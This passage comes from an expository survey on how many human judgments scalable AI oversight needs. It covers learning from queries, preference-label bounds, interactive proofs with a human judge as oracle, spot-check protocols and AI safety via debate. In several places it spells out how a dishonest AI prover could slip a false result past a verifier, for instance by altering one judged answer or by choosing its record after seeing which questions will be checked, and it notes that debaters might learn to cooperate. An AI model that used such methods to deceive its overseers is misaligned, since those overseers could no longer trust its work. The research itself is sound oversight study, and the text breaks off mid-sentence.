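All these counts are for computing one answer, M^O(x), about one document or one set of drafts. The checker has to start again for each new contract. A developer who trains a reward model is trying to learn O itself, which is more ambitious but could require fewer judgments in total over many contracts. However, the learner can't infer anything about the judge's answers to new questions from past answers without assuming something about O.

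*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) made the assumption explicit. The learner has to identify an unknown set that is known to be on a given list of hypotheses. Here, the set might contain all the clauses that the judge would find sound. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular item belongs to the set, so the checker's questions about single clauses are membership queries. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole set and asks whether it is exactly right. If it is wrong, the teacher returns a counterexample, an item that belongs to either the proposed set or the true one but not both.

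Suppose the unknown set contains exactly one string of l bits. An adversary can answer "no" to every membership query until only one string is left, which takes 2^l − 1 queries, or 1,048,575 for 20 bits. Equivalence queries don't help if the learner may propose only one-string sets, since each failed proposal eliminates only one string.

Counterexamples help a great deal if the learner may propose any set. It can then propose the majority vote of the remaining hypotheses, which is the set of items that more than half of them include. A counterexample is an item on which the majority was wrong, so it eliminates at least half of the hypotheses. With about a million hypotheses, 20 proposals are enough. For the hidden string, one proposal is enough, because the majority vote is the empty set and the counterexample is the string itself.

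Another of Angluin's algorithms uses both types of query. Suppose f yes-or-no features describe each clause, such as "has no cap on liability" or "renews automatically", and a clause is unsound if it contains any of b bad combinations of features. The learner does not know the combinations. It proceeds as follows:

1. Propose the current rule, which at first is that every clause is sound. If the rule is right, stop.
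2. Otherwise, take the counterexample, which is an unsound clause that the rule passes.
3. Remove its features one at a time, asking after each removal whether the clause is still unsound. Put a feature back if removing it makes the clause sound.
4. The remaining features are one of the bad combinations. Add it to the rule and return to step 1.

This takes at most b + 1 equivalence queries and bf membership queries. With 30 features (f) and five bad combinations (b), the limit is six proposals and 150 questions about single clauses, although the features can occur in more than a billion combinations.

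The counterexamples are essential. Angluin constructed rules of this type, with 30 features and 16 bad combinations, that can take 32,767 queries to identify if the teacher answers proposals with only yes or no. Angluin (1990) also proved, in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*, that if the rule can also depend on the absence of features, no polynomial-time algorithm can identify it using equivalence queries without membership queries.

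Equivalence queries are unsuitable for people because no lawyer can look at a rule and certify that it matches her judgment on every possible clause. Angluin thought it might be unreasonable to expect this of experts, and suggested testing the proposed rule on random examples instead. A rule that is wrong on at least 1% of clauses has less than a 5% chance of agreeing with the judge on all of 299 random clauses. But a rule that is wrong on 1% of clauses will still make about ten mistakes in a contract of 1,000 clauses, and one mistake can change the verdict. An approximation to O that is right on 99% of clauses may therefore be useless for computing M^O(x).

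### Learning from comparisons

Reward models usually learn from comparisons between two responses. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the source of these comparisons as a "preference oracle" and chooses informative pairs to reduce the number of queries.

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) proves a lower bound that applies to every learning algorithm. The learner goes through T episodes of H steps each. In each episode, r sources compare its behavior with an alternative, and given the pair, their labels are independent random draws. Regret is the total amount by which the learner falls short of the best policy, at most 1 per episode. For any algorithm there is some problem on which its expected regret is at least of the order of

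max{ √(dHT/r), ω }

or T, if that is smaller. This leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Here d measures the complexity of what the learner has to find out, roughly the number of unknown parameters, and ω is a limit on the total distortion in the sources' preferences.

With undistorted preferences, ω is zero, and the learner needs about dH/(rε²) episodes to bring the average regret per episode down to ε. Each episode uses r labels, so the total is about dH/ε² labels, regardless of the number of sources. For d = 100, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is on the order of 100,000 labels, and halving ε would quadruple it. In the binary search, halving the remaining uncertainty took only one more question, because the judge's answers contained no randomness.

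Developers often penalize a model for moving too far from a reference model. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) describes earlier results showing that about 1/ε samples can be enough when this penalty is part of the objective and the data adequately cover what the best policy does. At ε = 0.01, 1/ε is 100 times smaller than 1/ε².

The number of comparisons also depends on how pairs are chosen. To rank K responses to a prompt, a rater has to compare each pair of neighbors in the ranking directly, because no other comparison can show which of the two is better. If pairs are drawn at random, it may take a long time for all the neighboring pairs to appear. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) says that random pairs require on the order of K² log K comparisons per problem, but that K log K are enough if the learner chooses pairs the way a sorting algorithm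 does. For ten responses, random pairs take about 127 comparisons on average, while a good sorting method needs 22.

These formulas weight every label equally, even if the rater barely read the responses. In the model of *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), the information in a label is roughly proportional to the square of the rater's attention when the responses are close in quality. Four labels given with half attention then carry about as much information as one given with full attention. A developer who cuts the time per comparison to collect more labels may therefore learn less.

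### Agreement among people and AI agents

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much communication n agents, some human and some AI, need to reach approximate agreement on m objectives. (Nayebi writes M and N, but those letters already stand for the machine and the number of clauses.) Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and private information, exchange messages, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They agree when, for each objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ.

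Nayebi's general lower bound is that, for some objectives and initial beliefs, every possible protocol has to exchange at least

Ω(m n² log(1/ε)) bits

where Ω means "at least this much, up to a constant factor". Doubling the number of objectives doubles the bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. The bound holds even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

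Nayebi concludes that aligning AI with "all human values" is intractable and that developers should agree on a small set of objectives. The general bound supports this conclusion only if the number of objectives is enormous, for instance if every state of the world needs its own objective. With 1,000 objectives, ten agents, a tolerance of 1% and the constant set to 1, the bound is about 660,000 bits, or 83 kilobytes, which is less than a typical photograph.

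A stronger lower bound, Ω(m n² (Dν + log(1/ε))), applies to a narrower class of protocols, in which agents first establish common initial beliefs in a prescribed way and no single bit can shift the probabilities too sharply. Here D is the number of states and ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs are at the start. Since D can be exponentially large, this bound is better evidence of intractability, but a protocol outside the class might avoid it.

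The factor n² is also open to question. In an earlier version of the proof, Nayebi (2025) counts log(1/ε) bits for each pair of agents and sums over all pairs and objectives, without discussing messages that serve several pairs at once. If one agent broadcasts an estimate to nine others, the same bits serve nine pairs. In the post *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, Nayebi suggests that n may matter more than n² in practice because people care whether AIs agree with them but often don't care whether the AIs agree with one another.

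Counting messages is different from counting oracle queries. A judge who has read the whole contract can tell an AI the verdict in one bit, but may have made 1,000 judgments to reach it. Two AI agents can also exchange gigabytes of data without asking a person anything. Nayebi's lower bounds don't count the work of computing an expected score, and they count a bit sent from one AI to another the same as a bit from a person. Query complexity counts only the questions put to the judge. The goals also differ, because agents can agree on a wrong score, while a checker has to reach the verdict that follows from O's answers.

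Nayebi comes closer to counting queries in a second model, where agents have limited computing power and can evaluate an objective only by calling a black box. This model has separate time parameters for humans and AIs, because asking a person usually takes longer. Nayebi's protocol takes time exponential in D. Nayebi also proves an exponential lower bound, but only for protocols that rely on the same kind of sampling.

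The difference between bits and judgments also came up in the comments on Nayebi's post. One commenter suggested that a model might learn most of what it needs about human values in pretraining, and then need only a short pointer to the right ones. Nayebi replied that the lower bound applies regardless of where the bits come from. The commenter agreed, but estimated that 30 trillion tokens of training text contain about 10^15 bits, and noted that some bits are much easier to get than others. Getting bits from existing text takes no rater's time, so a bound on the total number of bits doesn't determine how many new judgments people have to make.

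## Can one AI prove its work to a judge who is a black box?

Without help, a checker has to ask the judge about nearly every clause of a contract. But the AI that drafted the contract may already have worked out, by predicting the judge's answers, that every clause is sound. If it could prove this to the checker, the judge might have to answer only a few questions. For ordinary computations, which don't involve a judge, Shamir's theorem IP = PSPACE provides powerful proofs of this type. But the proof of the theorem fails at one step if part of the computation is a person's judgment.

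### Checking a sum that is too long to compute

Shamir's proof turns logic into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Then "x AND y" becomes xy, "NOT x" becomes 1 − x, and "x OR y" becomes x + y − xy. The resulting polynomial agrees with the formula whenever its variables are 0 or 1, but it also has a value when a variable is, say, 37. The verifier uses these extra values to catch a lying prover. To keep the numbers small, the verifier works in a finite field, here the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, and replaces each result with its remainder after division by p.

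Take the formula (x₁ OR x₂) AND x₃, which becomes g = (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)x₃. The formula is true for three of the eight combinations of truth values, so g adds up to 3 over all eight. Suppose a prover claims that the sum is 4. The lecture notes *IP = PSPACE* describe how a verifier can test such a claim without adding up all the terms. With p = 101, it goes like this:

1. The verifier asks for the polynomial f(X) that results from replacing x₁ with X and adding up g over all values of x₂ and x₃. The true answer is X + 1.
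2. The verifier checks that f(0) + f(1) equals the claimed total. The true polynomial gives 1 + 2 = 3, so a prover who claims 4 has to send a different one, such as 2X + 1.
3. The verifier picks a random number, say 37. The prover now has to defend the claim that g(37, x₂, x₃) adds up to f(37). The true value is 38, but the false polynomial gives 75.
4. They do the same for x₂ and x₃, with new random numbers, say 5 and 10.
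5. The verifier calculates g(37, 5, 10) itself. The result is −1,430, or 85 modulo 101. It rejects if the prover's last polynomial gives anything else.

A lie goes undetected in a round only if the false polynomial and the true one agree at the random point. X + 1 and 2X + 1 agree only at 0, so the chance is 1 in 101. In general, two different polynomials of degree at most n agree on at most n points. With n variables, polynomials of degree at most n and a prime larger than 2^n, a liar's chance of escaping detection over all rounds is at most n²/2^n. For n = 100 this is less than 10^−26, although the sum has about 10^30 terms and the verifier does only a little arithmetic per round.

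To reach all of PSPACE, the same method has to cover formulas with "for every x" and "there exists an x". "For every x" becomes the product of the values at x = 0 and x = 1, and "there exists an x" becomes the OR of the two. Each of these steps can double the degree, and after 100 doublings the polynomial would be too long to write down. The proof keeps the degree low by replacing the polynomial after each step with one that has degree one in each variable and the same values when every variable is 0 or 1. This is possible because x² = x when x is 0 or 1.

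### A question about a clause that doesn't exist

To apply this to the contract, we pad it with blank clauses to 1,024 and number each clause with ten bits, x₁ to x₁₀. Let u(x) be 1 if the judge finds clause x unsound and 0 otherwise. The contract is acceptable if the sum of u over all the clauses is 0. The method above would reduce the claim that the sum is 0 to a claim about the value of u at one random point, which we could check by asking the judge one question.

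The question to the judge would be something like "Is clause (37, 5, 10, …) unsound?", but the judge can only answer questions about clauses whose numbers consist of zeros and ones. The contract has no clause (37, 5, 10, …), so the judge has nothing to read.

An answer could be defined using the only polynomial that has degree at most one in each of the ten variables and agrees with u on all 1,024 clauses. But its value at a random point is a weighted sum of all 1,024 judgments, so the verifier would need every judgment to calculate it. The prover could supply the value, but the verifier has no reason to believe the prover. With an ordinary formula, the verifier can see how the formula is built and substitute 37 for x₁, which it cannot do with a black box.

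*Quantum Advantage has Few Complexity Implications* (2026) recounts a result by Aaronson and Avi Wigderson that a single prover can again prove everything in PSPACE^O if the verifier may query a low-degree extension of O. Such an extension is a low-degree polynomial that agrees with O on ordinary questions and also has values at other points of a field. The verifier lacks these extra values when it can query only O.

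### Oracles that defeat every proof

*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) showed that for most oracles, no other interactive proof method works for every problem in PSPACE^O either. If a coin toss determines the oracle's answer to each question, then with probability 1 the class IP^O is strictly smaller than PSPACE^O.

The example is deciding whether the oracle answers yes to an odd number of the 2^n questions of length n. A machine with little memory can do this by asking the questions in order, storing only its position and whether the number of yes answers so far is odd. A polynomial-time verifier can ask only a tiny share of the questions. For n = 20, a verifier that asks n³ = 8,000 questions covers less than 1% of the 1,048,576. So there is some question q that the verifier is unlikely to ask.

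Now change the oracle's answer to q, which turns the correct verdict from yes to no. A cheating prover can act as the honest prover did before the change, and the verifier can detect the change only by asking q. If the verifier accepted with probability above 2/3 before the change and asks q with probability at most 1/3, it still accepts with probability above 1/3, which is more than soundness allows.

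Chang and colleagues proved a similar result for claims that *no* counterexample exists, which seem closer to a human judge's work than odd and even counts. A counterexample here is a group of n/2 questions that all get the answer yes. Anyone can demonstrate one by pointing to the group, but a single prover cannot in general prove that there is none. The claim "This contract has no unsound clause" has the same form.

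Chang and colleagues proved that a single prover can handle all of PSPACE^O, for every O, if the verifier only has to accept true claims with probability above one half and false claims with probability below it, by any margin, however small. This has limited practical use because a small margin requires many repetitions. In the contract example, a verifier that asks about one random clause catches a single bad clause out of 1,000 with probability 1/1,000, so it has to repeat the check thousands of times to be reliable. For PSPACE in general, the margin can be exponentially small, and the number of repetitions is then exponentially large.

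### Why AI safety theorists want results that relativize

A theorem relativizes if it stays true when every party is given the same oracle, whichever oracle that is. Complexity theorists first used this idea to find the limits of their methods. Mathematicians have known since 1975 that some oracles make P equal to NP and others make them different, so no argument that works for every oracle can settle whether P equals NP. IP = PSPACE does not relativize, and complexity theorists welcomed Shamir's proof of it because it showed that such barriers can be overcome.

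*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) reports that the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) takes a different view and holds that a result about interactive proofs must relativize if it is to matter for AI safety. The verifier in a safety protocol relies on people. We can ask a person questions, but we can't write the person down as a formula and evaluate it at a number such as 37. A theorem that requires this doesn't apply to human oversight. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason, which is that nobody knows what abilities future AI systems will have. A theorem that holds for every oracle still holds if those systems turn out to have abilities no one can describe in advance.

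AISI's researchers call this rule a heuristic, partly because they have not defined "non-relativizing result" precisely. They would welcome an exception, since methods that don't relativize are often stronger. They limit the rule to settings where the verifier is as messy as human judgment. If a program can check the answer, other methods are available. They also consider relativizing necessary but not sufficient. A single shared oracle represents human intuition and its limits, but not the limits of the machines' own intuition, which may prevent a debater from finding a flaw.

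When a reward model stands in for the judge, the verifier is an ordinary program rather than a messy one, so IP = PSPACE applies. But the proof then covers only the reward model's scores.

AISI's researchers also list what it takes to recover the power of three famous theorems once an oracle is present:

| Problems to cover | Enough without an oracle | Enough with any oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | one prover, who may be malicious | two competing provers |
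| NEXP | two provers who may collude but cannot communicate | two competing provers, each of whom the others can query as an oracle |
| RE ("yes" answers that some Turing machine can confirm, given unlimited time) | two provers who may collude and share entangled quantum bits | two competing provers with pointers to a memory of unlimited size |

The middle column allows the provers to conspire against the verifier, while the right-hand column makes the much stronger assumption that they are opponents who play their best against each other.

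### When every answer matters

The result of Chang and colleagues is about problems with exponentially many questions. A contract has only 1,000 clauses, so a verifier could ask about all of them, and the question is whether a prover can reduce the number it has to ask about. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that in general it can't. For every time limit t, there is a problem that a machine with a random oracle can solve in t steps, but for which any verifier needs a number of queries proportional to t. This holds even if the verifier can converse with the prover, receive a longer proof or use more computing time.

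To see why, suppose Judge A finds all 1,000 clauses of the contract sound, and Judge B agrees except about clause 613. When A is the judge, an honest AI can convince the verifier that the contract is acceptable. A dishonest AI can run the same program when B is the judge, replacing B's answer about clause 613 with "yes", so that it sends exactly the messages the honest AI would have sent under Judge A. The verifier can tell the difference only by asking the judge about clause 613.

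Since the messages are the same in both cases, they give the verifier no hint about where to look. The calculation for a randomized checker without help therefore still applies. In the worst case, a verifier helped by a single AI must ask the judge 500 questions for an error of 1/3 and 990 for an error of 1%, the same as with no AI.

Cryptography doesn't help here. It often helps when cheating would take an enormous amount of computation, but this dishonest AI does the same work as the honest one and changes one bit. This is why the theorem of Barbara and colleagues holds even if the proof only has to resist provers with limited computing power.

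A companion theorem covers problems where the prover must find something, such as a plan that a judge would approve at every step. The prover must send a number of bits proportional to t, even if the verifier can ask far more than t questions. An AI therefore can't always use a short summary to prove that a judge would approve a long plan.

### Spot checks for robust computations

The argument about clause 613 applies only if a single answer can change the verdict. Chen and colleagues consider computations without this weakness, which they call ε-robust because the output stays the same when anyone changes up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers. If an early change leads to different questions later, the oracle answers those new questions, and only the deliberate changes count towards ε.

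Suppose an AI hands over a record of all the questions and answers in a 1%-robust computation, and the record leads to the wrong result. More than 1% of the answers in it must then be wrong. A verifier that puts q randomly chosen questions to the judge misses all the wrong answers with probability at most

(1 − ε)^q

As with any random sample, the same q is enough for a thousand answers or a billion.

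The verifier also has to make sure that the record really leads to the claimed result, without reading all of it. When no question depends on an earlier answer, the protocol of Chen and colleagues works as follows:

1. The prover runs the computation and keeps the record.
2. The two parties run a "proof of proximity", a type of interactive proof in which the verifier reads only a few places in a long text and rejects if the text is far from every acceptable one. It ends with a list of places that the verifier wants to read.
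3. The prover sends the questions and answers at those places, and the verifier puts the same questions to the judge.
4. The prover shows, with an ordinary interactive proof, that the computation really asks these questions.

Without step 4, a dishonest AI could replace a difficult question with an easy one and truthfully report the judge's answer to it. Step 4 can use the polynomial method because the input alone determines the questions, without an oracle.

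This no longer works if questions depend on earlier answers, for example if the judge's view of clause 40 determines whether anyone asks about Schedule C. The verifier may need the answers to many of the first 699 questions to confirm that question 700 is the right one, so the computation it has to verify again includes calls to the oracle. Chen and colleagues therefore sort the questions into d levels, so that each question depends only on answers from lower levels, and run one proof of proximity per level.

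This plan has a gap because a proof of proximity shows only that the questions at one level follow from *some* record close to the true record of the levels below. Many records may be close enough, and they may lead to different questions. A dishonest prover could wait to see where the verifier looks and then choose whichever record suits it. Robustness doesn't prevent this, since it protects the final output but not the steps in between.

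Chen and colleagues fix this by having the prover send a checksum of each level at the start. A checksum is a shorter string calculated from a longer one, like the last digit of a book's ISBN, which exposes any single mistyped digit. They choose the checksums so that no two records close to the same original have the same one. The prover can still lie, but it must commit to one lie before it knows which questions the verifier will check. If that lie changes the final result, more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, and the spot checks will probably find one.

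### Oracles with algebraic structure

Their other exception makes no assumption about the computation, but it requires the oracle itself to be a low-degree polynomial that the verifier can query at any field point. This directly provides what the contract example lacked.

The prover builds a polynomial G whose value at i is the ith question, and a polynomial F whose value at i is the ith answer. If all the answers are right, F(z) = O(G(z)) for every z in the field, including values that don't correspond to a question. The prover commits to F and G cryptographically and shows that the computation accepts with these questions and answers. The verifier then picks a random field element u, asks for F(u) and G(u), and queries the oracle once, at G(u).

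A single wrong answer makes F and O(G) different polynomials, and different polynomials disagree almost everywhere. If their degree is a billion and the field has 2^128 elements, the chance of a wrong answer going unnoticed is about 3 in 10^30. An unstructured oracle lacks this algebraic structure, so a wrong answer affects only one place out of t and the verifier has to check many places.

### How many questions the judge has to answer

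Chen and colleagues present four protocols. In the table, n is the length of the input, D is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step depends on the previous one, and 2^−σ is the permitted probability of accepting a false result. Entries marked "about" omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Condition | May questions depend on earlier answers? | Soundness | Questions to the oracle | Rounds |
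|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-robust computation | no | statistical | about σ/ε | about D |
| ε-robust computation | yes, in d levels | statistical | about σd/ε | about dD |
| ε-robust computation | yes | computational | about 1/ε | constant |
| low-degree oracle | yes | computational | 1 | about log n |

Statistical soundness means that a prover, however much computing power it has, can get a false result accepted only with small probability. Computational soundness gives this guarantee only against provers that run in polynomial time, and only if certain problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The third protocol, for example, replaces the checksums with a hash tree, which compresses the whole record into one short string. The protocol is secure as long as the prover can't find two records that compress to the same string.

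The distinction matters more when the prover is a very capable AI. Guan and colleagues note that AI is increasing scrutiny of cryptographic assumptions. They cite AI-discovered results, still under review, that would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve. If the results are correct, there is also a subexponential algorithm for the problem underlying elliptic-curve cryptography. The protocols of Chen and colleagues rely on hash functions and lattice problems instead, but an AI capable enough to need this kind of oversight is also the most likely to find a weakness in them.

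For ε = 1%, the third protocol makes 2/ε = 200 checks. At three minutes each, they take ten hours of the judge's time, and the chance of missing every wrong answer is at most 13.5%. Reducing this chance to 1% takes 459 checks, or about 23 hours. A full review of a computation with 1,000 questions takes 50 hours, so the spot checks save roughly half the time. With a million questions, a full review takes 50,000 hours, while the spot checks still take about 23 hours.

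Statistical soundness requires more queries. An error below 1% requires σ = 7, so σ/ε is 700. Five levels of questions raise this to 3,500, before multiplying by constants that the theorem doesn't specify. Such a protocol is useless for a contract of 1,000 clauses, but it may be useful for much larger tasks.

Guan and colleagues reduce this overhead by taking advantage of the prover being a program on the verifier's own computer. The verifier saves the prover's state, asks for one entry of the record, then restores the saved state before asking for another. The prover can't adapt its answer to earlier questions it doesn't remember, so the verifier doesn't need a hash tree to hold it to a single record. This gives statistical soundness with about 1/ε questions, regardless of the number of levels, but only if the prover can't store information outside the saved state.

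They also tested their protocol, using a program that recognizes handwritten digits from six pixels as the judge. The computation showed this judge many random six-pixel views of an image and took a majority vote. As the number of views grew from 256 to about 67 million, the median number of questions the verifier asked stayed between 74 and 80. The chance of error was limited to 2^−40, about one in a trillion. So few questions are enough only if roughly 30% of the answers would have to be wrong to change the result. If 1% were enough to change it (ε = 1%), the same error limit would take about 2,760 questions. At the largest sizes, the prover took about 60 times as long as the computation itself.

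### Does human judgment meet either condition?

Human judgment almost certainly isn't a low-degree polynomial, and even if it were, the judge couldn't answer a question about clause (37, 5, 10, …). Chen and colleagues suggest applying this protocol to databases, since any database has a low-degree extension. That is more realistic, but someone the verifier trusts has to read the whole database to compute the extension. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

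Robustness is more promising, and it depends on the task as much as on the judge. For example, the question of whether most published papers support a claim is robust unless the papers are split almost evenly. Chen and colleagues require the computation to be robust on every possible input, which rules out even this example, because some sets of papers will be evenly split. Guan and colleagues require robustness only for the input at hand, but the verifier then needs some reason to think that this input isn't a close case.

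The contract isn't robust, since one answer can change the verdict. Chen and colleagues argue that people make mistakes anyway, so a result that depends on a few human answers doesn't mean much. This is reasonable for a literature review but not for a contract. If clause 613 signs away the client's house, it doesn't matter that the other 999 clauses are fine. Guan and colleagues give the example of an AI that reads hundreds of pages of company records to determine which laws the company has broken. A single email may be decisive there too.

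Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless mistakes, but it doesn't reduce the work of verifying the contract. Suppose 101 people judge each of the 1,000 clauses, and a clause passes if most of them find it sound. Changing 51 answers about one clause is enough to change the verdict on the contract. That is about 0.05% of the 101,000 answers, so the verifier needs around 4,000 spot checks, four times as many as there are clauses. Adding more judges per clause doesn't help, because the number of answers needed to change the verdict grows roughly in proportion to the total.

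Redundancy also works only if people make different mistakes. According to AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory*, human biases are highly correlated across judges and over time. If most lawyers misread a certain type of clause, a majority vote among them will give the wrong reading.

### The case against debate

Chen and colleagues turned to a single prover because they doubt the assumptions behind debate. Debate needs two equally capable AI systems that have an incentive to oppose each other, and one of them must argue for the truth. Chen and colleagues worry most about the last requirement, because it depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may not be true for every subject.

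The hope is that training rewards whichever debater exposes a false claim, so that telling the truth becomes the winning strategy. Nobody has to choose an honest AI as a debater, so "one of them is truthful" is a slightly uncharitable description. Debate still fails if neither debater can find the flaw, or if they learn to cooperate.

The two approaches also fail in different ways. If a single prover is dishonest or incompetent, the verifier will probably reject its work, which only wastes effort. In a debate, if the debater defending the truth is incompetent, the verifier may accept a false claim. This favors the single prover, at least on tasks that are robust and can be written as an exact circuit, as these protocols require. But if one bad clause can ruin a contract, a judge working with a single prover still has to read nearly all of it, while in a debate the opponent can point to the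 clause.

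## How do two competing debaters reduce the judgments needed to a constant?

If someone points a judge to an unsound clause in a contract, the judge can confirm the flaw with one question. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems to point out such flaws. Two systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements, then a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors.

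Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this one line of argument and ignores everything else about the two places. The researchers argue that one line is enough if both debaters are strong. Each debater picks the best available reply, so the line they follow is evidence about the whole tree of possible arguments. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

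Irving and colleagues acknowledge that all this depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

### Debate as a game

To find out what debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. If H answers a question q without any debate, it can solve the problems in P. If Alice may make one statement x for H to check, the answer is yes when some x satisfies H(q, x) = 1, which gives NP. If Bob may then reply with a statement y, the answer is yes when Alice has an x that works against every y. With more rounds, the condition becomes

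∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Alice chooses the statements marked ∃ and Bob those marked ∀, so the formula is true exactly when Alice can win whatever Bob does.

The order of the moves matters. In the claim "there is a bit x such that, for every bit y, x equals y", Alice has to name x first. Bob then names the opposite bit and Alice loses, so the claim is false. If the claim is instead "for every bit y, there is a bit x equal to y", Bob moves first and Alice wins by copying him, so it is true.

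If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of q, debate decides exactly the problems in PSPACE. The proof has two short parts:

1. Debate can decide every problem in PSPACE. A textbook theorem turns any such problem into a formula of this type with polynomially many ∃s and ∀s, and the debaters play the game that the formula describes.
2. Debate can't decide anything else. A machine can work out who wins by trying every possible debate in turn. This takes exponential time, but the machine only has to store the debate it is currently trying and its place in the search, so a polynomial amount of tape is enough.

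Counting primes shows how such a game works. There are 172 primes below 1,024, but suppose Alice claims 173. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to 173. The true numbers are 97 and 75, so at least one of hers is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After ten rounds she is making a false claim about a single number, and H tests whether that number is prime. H has done ten additions and one primality test, although the original claim was about 1,024 numbers.

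### Why the proof survives any oracle

Shamir's single-prover protocol failed with an oracle because the verifier needed a judgment about clause (37, 5, 10, …), which doesn't exist. In a debate, the debaters fill in ordinary values for all the x's, and then H runs once on a complete and meaningful question. If H may query O, we write H^O and change nothing else. The machine that searches through all possible debates can query O too, so the second part of the proof also holds. Chen and colleagues describe the second prover as what must be added to get relativization back.

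Debate can even decide whether O answers yes to an odd number of the 2^n questions of length n, the problem that Chang and colleagues used to show that a single prover can fail. Alice says whether the number of yes answers in each half of the questions is odd or even, and Bob points to a half where she is wrong. They repeat this within the chosen half until, after n rounds, one question is left. The verifier asks O only that question, out of 1,048,576 when n = 20.

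Complexity theorists knew most of this before anyone applied it to AI. Li and colleagues trace the idea to 1981 work by Chandra and colleagues on alternating Turing machines. In 1997, Feige and Kilian showed that two competing provers can settle PSPACE problems in fewer rounds than standard interactive proofs need. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that Feige and Kilian's technique is algebraic and does not relativize.

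### Cross-examination

In the debates described so far, each debater remembers everything said earlier and can adjust its answers to suit the point it is defending. If a contract refers to "delivery", a debater could say the word means the day the goods leave the warehouse when defending clause 12, and later say it means the day they arrive when defending clause 80. Each defense may sound right alone. If the opponent can question a fresh copy of the debater that hasn't seen the dispute, that copy doesn't know which meaning will be convenient later. Whichever meaning the copy gives, the opponent can quote it against one of the two defenses.

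Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit this idea, cross-examination, to 2020 work by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano. In their definition, both debaters and the verifier may question separate copies of either debater, and the copies can't communicate. The verifier can also look up selected parts of the transcript instead of reading all of it. With language models, a developer can run several copies or, to use less compute, remove the earlier messages from a single model's context before asking the next question.

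Cross-examination extends the power of unbounded debaters from PSPACE to NEXP, where the proof of a "yes" answer may be exponentially long. Nobody could send or read a proof of 2^100 lines, but a copy of A can say what is on line t, and writing down t takes only about 100 bits. No copy knows what the others were asked or what B has objected to, so their answers have to come from one fixed text. If A's claim is false, every such text contains a line that doesn't follow from the lines it depends on. B finds such a line, and the verifier asks fresh copies of A for that line and the few others needed to check it.

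### Debaters who run out of time

This only works if the honest debater can work out what to say. Irving and colleagues report that the best known algorithm for counting primes with up to n bits takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, which is about 10^30 for n = 200. An honest Alice couldn't give the right count, and an honest Bob might not know which half of a wrong count was false. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results only as analogies and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

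Brown-Cohen and colleagues object to assuming that debaters have unlimited computation, for two reasons. A protocol designed for such debaters might let the honest one win only by a brute-force search through all possible solutions, which no language model can carry out. And when both debaters have limited time, the dishonest one may have the advantage. They therefore make the amount of computation the honest debater needs part of the definition.

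A (P_time, V_time, q)-debate protocol consists of an honest strategy for A, an honest strategy for B, and a verifier V. The three quantities in brackets are its costs:

- P_time is the time an honest debater needs.
- V_time is the time the verifier needs.
- q is the number of questions the verifier puts to the oracle O.

A argues that the answer to x is yes, and B argues that it is no. As in other interactive proofs, the verifier must accept true claims with probability at least c and false ones with probability at most s. In a debate, an honest debater on the right side must be able to guarantee this, whatever its opponent does. When the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question and no party uses randomness, c is 1 and s is 0, so the honest debater always wins.

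A protocol is doubly-efficient if P_time is polynomial in the input length n while the verifier does far less work. V_time should grow at most linearly with n and the question length l, and q should grow more slowly than n and ideally stay constant.

The limit on P_time applies only to the honest debater, and the dishonest one must lose even with unlimited computation. Irving and colleagues had to assume that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues have to prove this for each protocol under their definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also restate the definition as a zero-sum game in which a debater's payoff is its probability of winning. The debater with the right answer always has a strategy within the time limit that wins more than half the time, which is their reason for training models by having them play the game against each other.

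### First protocol: halve the computation

Suppose a machine M takes T steps to process an input and uses S squares of tape. A configuration is a complete snapshot of M at one moment, including its state, the contents of its tape and the position of its head. A claims that M accepts, and B disputes this. They proceed as follows:

1. A states the configuration that M is in halfway through the computation.
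2. B says whether A is wrong about the first half or the second half.
3. They repeat this on the half that B has called wrong, until only one step of M is left. (The listing in the paper sends them into the other half, evidently by mistake.)
4. The verifier checks that all of A's configurations are well formed and that the last step follows from M's instructions. If that step is a query to O, the verifier asks O.

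If M accepts, an honest A can run M once, record the run, and give the true configuration in every round. Both halves are then always correct, so B has nothing false to point to. If M doesn't accept, at least one half must be wrong whatever configuration A names, since two correct halves would make A's whole claim correct. B can therefore pick a false half in every round until only a single step is left to check.

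Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the costs of this protocol are

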